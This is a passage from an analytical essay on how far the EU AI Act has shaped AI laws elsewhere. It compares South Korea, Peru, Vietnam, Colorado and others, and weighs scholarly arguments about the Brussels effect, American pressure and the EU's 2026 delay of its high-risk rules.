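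He gives two reasons why they followed it anyway. The ministry's AI division descends from a telecommunications regulator that had gradually extended its authority to internet platforms, and a single AI law for every sector would extend it further. The ministry also needed the support of progressive lawmakers and civil society groups, who wanted EU-style protection. Two later guidelines also refer to the EU. The guideline on high-impact duties lists the AI Act as one of its three sources, alongside a Korean standards body's guideline and the American NIST framework. The guideline on impact assessments includes a commitment to revise it to match the EU's template once that exists.

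Some evidence suggests that South Korea's AI law originated independently of the EU AI Act. The government announced plans for AI legislation in December 2019, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the Act, under the principle "allow first, regulate later". That principle stayed in the bills until 2024, when the National Assembly removed it after objections from civil society groups and the Human Rights Commission. Ministry officials have informally implied that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting the industry and accepted regulation as a political concession.

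The table of contents of South Korea's AI law (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025) shows a whole chapter on matters such as start-ups, training data, industrial clusters and data centres, but only a few articles on binding duties for AI companies. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes the law as a mixture of a European type that stresses rights and an American type that promotes industry, and places it closer to the American type. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) groups it with Japan's law among those that focus on innovation.

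Korean lawmakers also drew on foreign models other than the EU's. Their bills used the term "high-risk" AI until late 2024, when lawmakers merged nineteen of them and changed the term to "high-impact", which Park traces to Canada's AIDA. He also traces the duties for the most powerful systems partly to a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Since the Canadian government had partly aligned AIDA with the EU's draft, some of the EU's influence may have reached South Korea through Canada.

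Park sits on the presidential council and wants South Korea to regulate AI sector by sector, so it helps him to present the law as a poor copy. The ministry promotes the law as friendly to innovation, so it has reason to play down the European influence. Their accounts are still compatible, because the officials explain why the law contains regulation at all and Park explains where its design came from. Most plausibly, the promotional chapter is South Korea's own, the high-impact duties are a weaker imitation of the EU's, and the computing threshold comes from the US. This amounts to a weak de jure Brussels effect, which the ministry weakened further by narrowing the high-impact category and exempting employers and other businesses that merely use AI.

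### Peru and Vietnam

Peru passed Law 31814 in July 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. The law is short and mainly promotes AI. Most of the resemblance to the AI Act comes from its implementing regulation, which the government issued on 9 September 2025 and which took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as South Korea's law. Like the AI Act, the regulation separates prohibited uses from high-risk ones. Bologa writes that Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's blueprint, and reports doubts about whether the country has the oversight bodies to enforce them. The final AI Act was available to the regulation's drafters, which is consistent with EU influence. However, Bologa points only to the similarity and offers no statement from the drafters, so emulation is likely but not proven.

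Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law on 10 December 2025. It took effect on 1 March 2026, though systems already in use have at least until March 2027 to comply. The law replaced the AI provisions of a law on the digital technology industry that had been in force for only two months. It sorts AI systems into three levels of risk and requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems before use. The conformity assessment is better evidence of EU influence than the risk levels, because it is part of the AI Act's product safety approach and is missing from the Korean law. Vietnamese lawyers were also looking at other models. Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese law journal, published a detailed account of South Korea's Act ten weeks before the vote.

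### Colorado and the route through the states

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 applied to "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions about people, for example on jobs, health care, education or housing. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law required reasonable care from both the developers of these systems and the businesses that used them, as well as annual impact assessments. Almada notes that American lawyers described the law as influenced by the EU's approach. The term "high-risk" and the separate duties for developers and users support that description, but the law had no conformity assessment, and Park classes it as a consumer protection law. The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court, and Illinois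 Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) reports that a federal court stayed enforcement in April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced it.

Colorado's new law drops the "high-risk" category, the duty of care and the annual assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, and that it requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to fears of overregulation, and cites federal pressure on the states and the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay its own rules.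 That agreement came too late to have prompted the committee that recommended the changes, but the European Commission had already proposed the delay in November 2025.

Siegmann and Anderljung had expected EU-style rules to reach the US federal government, if at all, through the states. Colorado adopted such rules, but the federal government did not follow. Instead, in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a single federal framework that would override them. DLA Piper (2026) sees Colorado's repeal as part of a national trend towards narrower state laws. The firm compares Colorado's remaining rules most closely to California's privacy regulations, which also cover automated decisions. Colorado gives people a broader right than California does to have a human review an adverse decision, but no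 right to opt out of the technology.

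## The dispute over how far the Act's influence reaches

Anda Bologa's 2025 survey for CEPA found that the AI Act had few imitators. She counted Peru as one and described Canada and Brazil as the only countries drafting similar frameworks. The United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan all preferred lighter rules. Canada's bill had already lapsed, and the survey omitted Chile's. Vietnam later passed its own law, but the list of imitators is still short after these corrections.

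Bologa partly blames the Act itself. She cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who sees it as a patchwork of product safety audits, fundamental rights tests and voluntary codes, and adds that even EU lawyers struggle to follow it. This contradicts Bradford's view that EU law is a convenient template because it is precise. The EU also legislated before international bodies had finished their own work on AI, and its rules make companies pay for compliance before launch. Bologa thinks a scandal, such as a death caused by a self-driving car, could still lead governments to look for a ready-made law.

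### Governments that chose another route

Her account of the UK was still accurate in mid-2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) lists 44 UK provisions on general-purpose AI in place or under discussion on 30 July, none of which requires a developer to have its models evaluated. The government's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models by agreement with the companies. The UK does prohibit some harmful uses of AI, for instance to protect children, but bans of this kind mostly developed from older criminal and online safety law, so they are poor evidence of copying from the EU Act.

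Japan has changed more. Bologa described it as relying on voluntary frameworks, but its parliament passed an AI law in May 2025. That law mainly promotes research and use and contains no fines. Japan's two duties to report serious AI incidents come from a guideline on government purchasing and bind only public bodies and their suppliers.

Switzerland decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and to adjust existing laws where necessary. The government gave itself until the end of 2026 to produce a draft. Bologa notes that Swiss officials want to stay compatible with the EU to avoid disadvantaging Swiss companies, but are wary of EU-style requirements.

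Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses, and reporting serious incidents. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no provider of a general-purpose model had a binding duty to report serious incidents, and South Korea was the only country to have legislated binding duties for such providers on its own initiative. The study leaves out the United States and China. It also covers only general-purpose AI, so it cannot show how far the high-risk rules have spread, the part of the Act that Siegmann and Anderljung expected other countries to copy most readily.

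Neither this study nor *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), published the same month, measures how much wording national AI laws share. The second paper compares government strategies and finds that they agree more on research and efficiency than on regulation. But strategies are not laws, and two governments can both promise "trustworthy AI" without either having read the other's document. The best evidence of textual copying still comes from individual cases, such as the European Portuguese wording in Brazil's bill.

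### Would the Act export weak protection of rights?

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) argue that if other countries copy the Act, this could harm the values the EU wants to promote. Most participants in this debate assume that the EU would welcome such copying.

Their argument starts with the EU's limited powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have allowed it to. They have given it no general power to protect fundamental rights, so the AI Act rests mainly on its power to harmonise the rules of the internal market. Within this power, the EU chose a product safety approach, in which it had decades of experience.

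Product safety law treats a risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a lift because engineers can estimate how often a cable will fail and how much harm would follow. It works less well for fundamental rights, because some harms to rights are hard to quantify and others are small in each case but add up. If hundreds of employers use a screening tool that slightly lowers the score of every applicant from a poor district, no single rejection looks serious, but together they could shut the district's residents out of good jobs.

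The Act also leaves much of the interpretation to private parties. Its requirements for high-risk systems are abstract, so providers have to interpret them when building software. Technical standards are supposed to help, but private bodies write them in technical language and with little public involvement. Almada and Radu doubt that these bodies have the legitimacy to decide what protecting a fundamental right requires.

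They then apply Bradford's five conditions and predict a limited Brussels effect, mostly for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They do not expect the market to spread the Act's prohibitions, because a company can keep selling a banned system wherever it is legal. Where the Act spreads, its weak protection of rights would spread too, an outcome called the Brussels side effect.

Almada and Radu think the side effect is more likely de facto than de jure. Companies and the public may assume that a system that meets strict EU standards is safe for people's rights, and developers may then neglect whatever the standards leave out. Foreign legislatures have more freedom, because most can legislate on fundamental rights directly and need not present such a law as a product safety measure. But AI regulation takes technical knowledge that many governments lack. Some will write simpler rules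 that suit their resources, and others may in effect outsource the difficult parts to the EU and copy the Act's shortcomings too.

One weakness of the argument is that it depends on what law a country would otherwise have had. If it would have had no AI law, a copy of the Act probably protects people's rights better than nothing. The side effect is a loss only if the copy displaces a stronger law or makes people wrongly think the problem is solved. Because the EU also has the GDPR and laws against discrimination, a country that copied only the Act would have less protection than the EU has.

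Brazil is evidence against the de jure version of the thesis. Its drafters worked from the EU's text but added a chapter of individual rights. However, Brazil had a committee of jurists, an existing data protection law and active civil society groups, so it is not the kind of country that most worried Almada and Radu.

South Korea's law protects people affected by AI poorly. The ministry's narrow reading of the law is a better explanation for this than the EU's product safety approach, which can hardly be the reason because South Korea did not adopt conformity assessment. Vietnam did adopt it, so its law is a better test of that approach, but the law is still too new to judge.

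### The Council of Europe convention

Almada and Radu also feared that a Council of Europe treaty would spread the Act's approach. The Council of Europe, whose 46 members include every EU country, was finishing a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in early 2024. The draft of December 2023 set out principles for all AI systems in its scope, whereas the Act concentrates on the riskier ones. A separate method for assessing effects on rights, called HUDERIA, was to accompany the treaty. The treaty could therefore have made up for some of the Act's gaps. But the EU's draft negotiating mandate required the Commission to seek a risk-based approach that was fully compatible with the Act and gave technical standards and certification an important role.

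That did not happen, at least in the text that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. The final convention has no list of high-risk uses and no conformity assessment. It keeps general principles such as human dignity, equality and privacy, and it requires countries to provide remedies when an AI system violates human rights. Its definition of an AI system is close to the Act's, but both follow the OECD's. The EU's influence is more plausible in the duty to manage risks according to how severe and probable they are, though these are risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

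Almada and Radu were right that the convention would not fill the gaps, but wrong to expect the AI Act to be the cause. The convention binds public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but lets each country choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector. The United States, which took part in the talks as an observer, had pressed for companies to be left out. HUDERIA also became voluntary guidance.

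A Swiss law based on the convention would count as a de jure effect "at one remove", in Greenleaf's phrase, only if the EU had got its standards into the convention. The convention contains little that is distinctive of the AI Act, so such a law would be very weak evidence of EU influence. The convention's reach is also uneven. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the others were rich OECD members, so no African country took part.

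### Why governments might copy less, or only in part

Almada's paper with Radu was about what would happen if the Act spread. In his 2025 article, he asks how far it will spread, and he expects the Act to have less influence than the GDPR.

He gives two kinds of reason. The first is friction, meaning existing conditions that make copying difficult or less useful. The Act may not be stricter than other countries' laws, particularly on fundamental rights, so complying with it would not guarantee compliance elsewhere. Many countries also lack the experts to implement its rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The second is active resistance. Companies may lobby against EU-style rules if they find them burdensome or can easily make a separate product for Europe. Legislators who value digital sovereignty, meaning control over their country's technology and data, may deliberately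 avoid the EU's model. In the related draft chapter *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada (2025) adds that the Act reflects peculiarities of the EU's legal system that other countries do not share.

Almada described a shortage of experts as a reason to copy the Act in 2024 and as a reason not to in 2025. These claims can both be true, because adopting a text takes far fewer experts than enforcing it. A government with few specialists might therefore pass an EU-style law and then barely apply it, as the doubts about Peru's oversight bodies suggest.

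The effect of digital sovereignty on the Act's influence is harder to assess. Mok observes in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many countries want their own AI companies and language models trained on their own languages and cultures. That gives them a reason to avoid burdening new local firms. Privacy law gave them no such reason because it was aimed largely at foreign platforms. South Korea's law fits this explanation because it has a long chapter on promoting the industry. But Brazil's Senate passed an EU-style bill even though Brazil also talks about sovereignty.

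The EU also has more competitors than it did with the GDPR. China published a plan for global AI governance in July 2025 that emphasises cooperation and technology sharing. American states have become another source of ideas. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois on the most advanced AI as apparently coordinated, with shared definitions and core duties. South Korea had already taken its computing threshold from California.

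Crum expects governments to behave this way. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which several governments face the same uncertain problem, try different solutions and copy selectively from one another. On this view, the AI Act is one experiment among several, and the EU also learns from the others. He thinks the Act is hard to copy because most of it sets out procedures. Of its 113 articles, 44 concern high-risk systems and only one contains the prohibitions, yet the prohibitions are among the few parts concrete enough for another country to copy.

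The foreign laws support the general idea of selective copying better than this prediction. South Korea copied selectively, as Crum describes, combining an EU design with a Canadian term and a Californian number. But it left out the prohibitions, which should have been easy to copy, and Vietnam adopted conformity assessment, which should have been difficult. A procedure may be easy to copy if a government is willing to fill in the details later, whereas a ban is politically difficult from the start, especially if the police want to use the technology.

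Crum's theory also assumes that governments learn from results. There are no results yet for the high-risk rules, so governments have so far copied selectively without much evidence of what works.

### Does the EU force its rules on poorer countries?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-aligned think tank, thinks the EU has far too much influence. Its paper *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". ITIF argues that countries depend on the EU for trade and investment, so they adopt rules they had no part in writing and that burden local firms more than large Western ones.

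ITIF's best evidence concerns privacy. According to a study it cites, digital trade rose by up to 14% for countries whose data protection the Commission had recognised as adequate. Kenya adopted a privacy law close to the GDPR with the EU's active support, but the Commission had still not given it that recognition when ITIF was writing. ITIF's complaint about how the EU treats poorer countries is reasonable.

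The evidence of economic harm is less convincing. ITIF cites a study that found restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR did not apply until May 2018.

The charge is weaker still for the AI Act, which offers no equivalent of an adequacy decision. A foreign company that sells a high-risk system in the EU must follow the Act whether or not its own country has copied it, so copying the Act doesn't give a country easier access to the EU market. ITIF itself says that conformity with the EU is no longer essential and that India and South Africa have declined to follow the Act. It names only three countries with AI Act-style laws or proposals: Brazil, Peru and Turkey. It correctly dates Peru's law to July 2023, but does not explain how a law passed before the Act was final could replicate it. Turkey's proposal is better evidence of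 influence, since ITIF reports that its drafters paid particular attention to the Act, but that does not amount to coercion.

In an academic version of the worry, the pressure comes from companies instead of the EU's trade power. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan firms that export to the EU will comply with the Act and then lobby their government to impose the same rules on their domestic rivals. This is possible, but Siegmann and Anderljung found very few cases of such lobbying in other fields. The paper argues more convincingly that Guatemala would need to spend heavily on technology and staff to apply EU-style rules, even if it adopted them freely.

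### The 2026 case for a revival

In 2026, some commentators thought the Brussels effect was returning. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* relied on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of disclosures by 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cited the AI Act, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU, with more in the United States than in any other non-EU country.

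This percentage represents a small number of companies. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that only 13% of the companies had any formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. So about 3% of the sample, or roughly a hundred companies, were non-EU firms that cited it. Hajdari writes that these firms have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a company that sells AI systems in Europe is not exempt because its headquarters are in California. Some of these firms may be describing a law that already binds them, which would be extraterritorial application and not even a de facto Brussels effect.

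None of this is direct evidence about foreign legislation, but it could matter indirectly, through lobbying, if companies follow EU rules everywhere. Whether they will is disputed. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that they will not, because a provider can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full EU documentation only in Europe. On the opposing view, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, companies that build the most advanced models have a stronger motive to support EU-style rules abroad than companies that sell hiring software.

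### American pressure and the EU's own delay

The US government now treats EU technology rules as a trade dispute. Almada notes that President Trump signalled early in 2025 that he would oppose European rules he considered unfair. American think tanks supply arguments for opposing them. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, warns that compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment in AI and help China catch up, and she wants Europe to simplify its rules.

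This pressure could weaken the Act's influence by changing the Act or by discouraging other countries from copying it. There is better evidence for the first. In August 2025 Crum reported that American pressure and complaints from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider a pause. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus that November, and legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties by a year or more. The delay also had causes within Europe. The technical standards that companies were supposed to rely on were late, and France and Germany worried about burdening start-ups.

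There is less evidence of direct pressure on other countries' AI laws. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil's trade practices, including its treatment of digital trade. The investigation gave Brazilian legislators a reason to expect trouble with the United States over any law that imposes costs on American technology companies, though it did not single out the AI bill.

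Critics of the delay fear that the EU is giving up its influence for little in return. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned, before the Omnibus, that Europe could lose its regulatory sway without gaining technological independence, because its real problems were underfunding, divided markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose views Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks the Act has already faltered. He thinks EU technology rules used to spread partly because few politicians elsewhere paid attention to them, and that politicians do pay attention now that AI is a matter of national strategy.

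The few cases do not suggest that the EU's delay has led foreign governments to abandon the Act as a model. Vietnam passed its law, which includes conformity assessment, three weeks after the Commission proposed the delay. South Korean amendment bills that would bring the country's law closer to the Act came after the EU had agreed to postpone its rules, though the bills may fail. Colorado did repeal its law, but the state's own political and legal disputes explain that well enough.

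The Omnibus also left the classification of high-risk systems unchanged. It strengthened central supervision in one respect, as some providers must now report serious incidents directly to the EU's AI Office instead of to national authorities. Other governments can therefore copy much the same text as before, but the delay means the EU cannot yet show them that it works. A government that wants to see how the rules for hiring or credit scoring perform in practice will have to wait until at least 2028, and by then it may have written its own law or copied another jurisdiction's.
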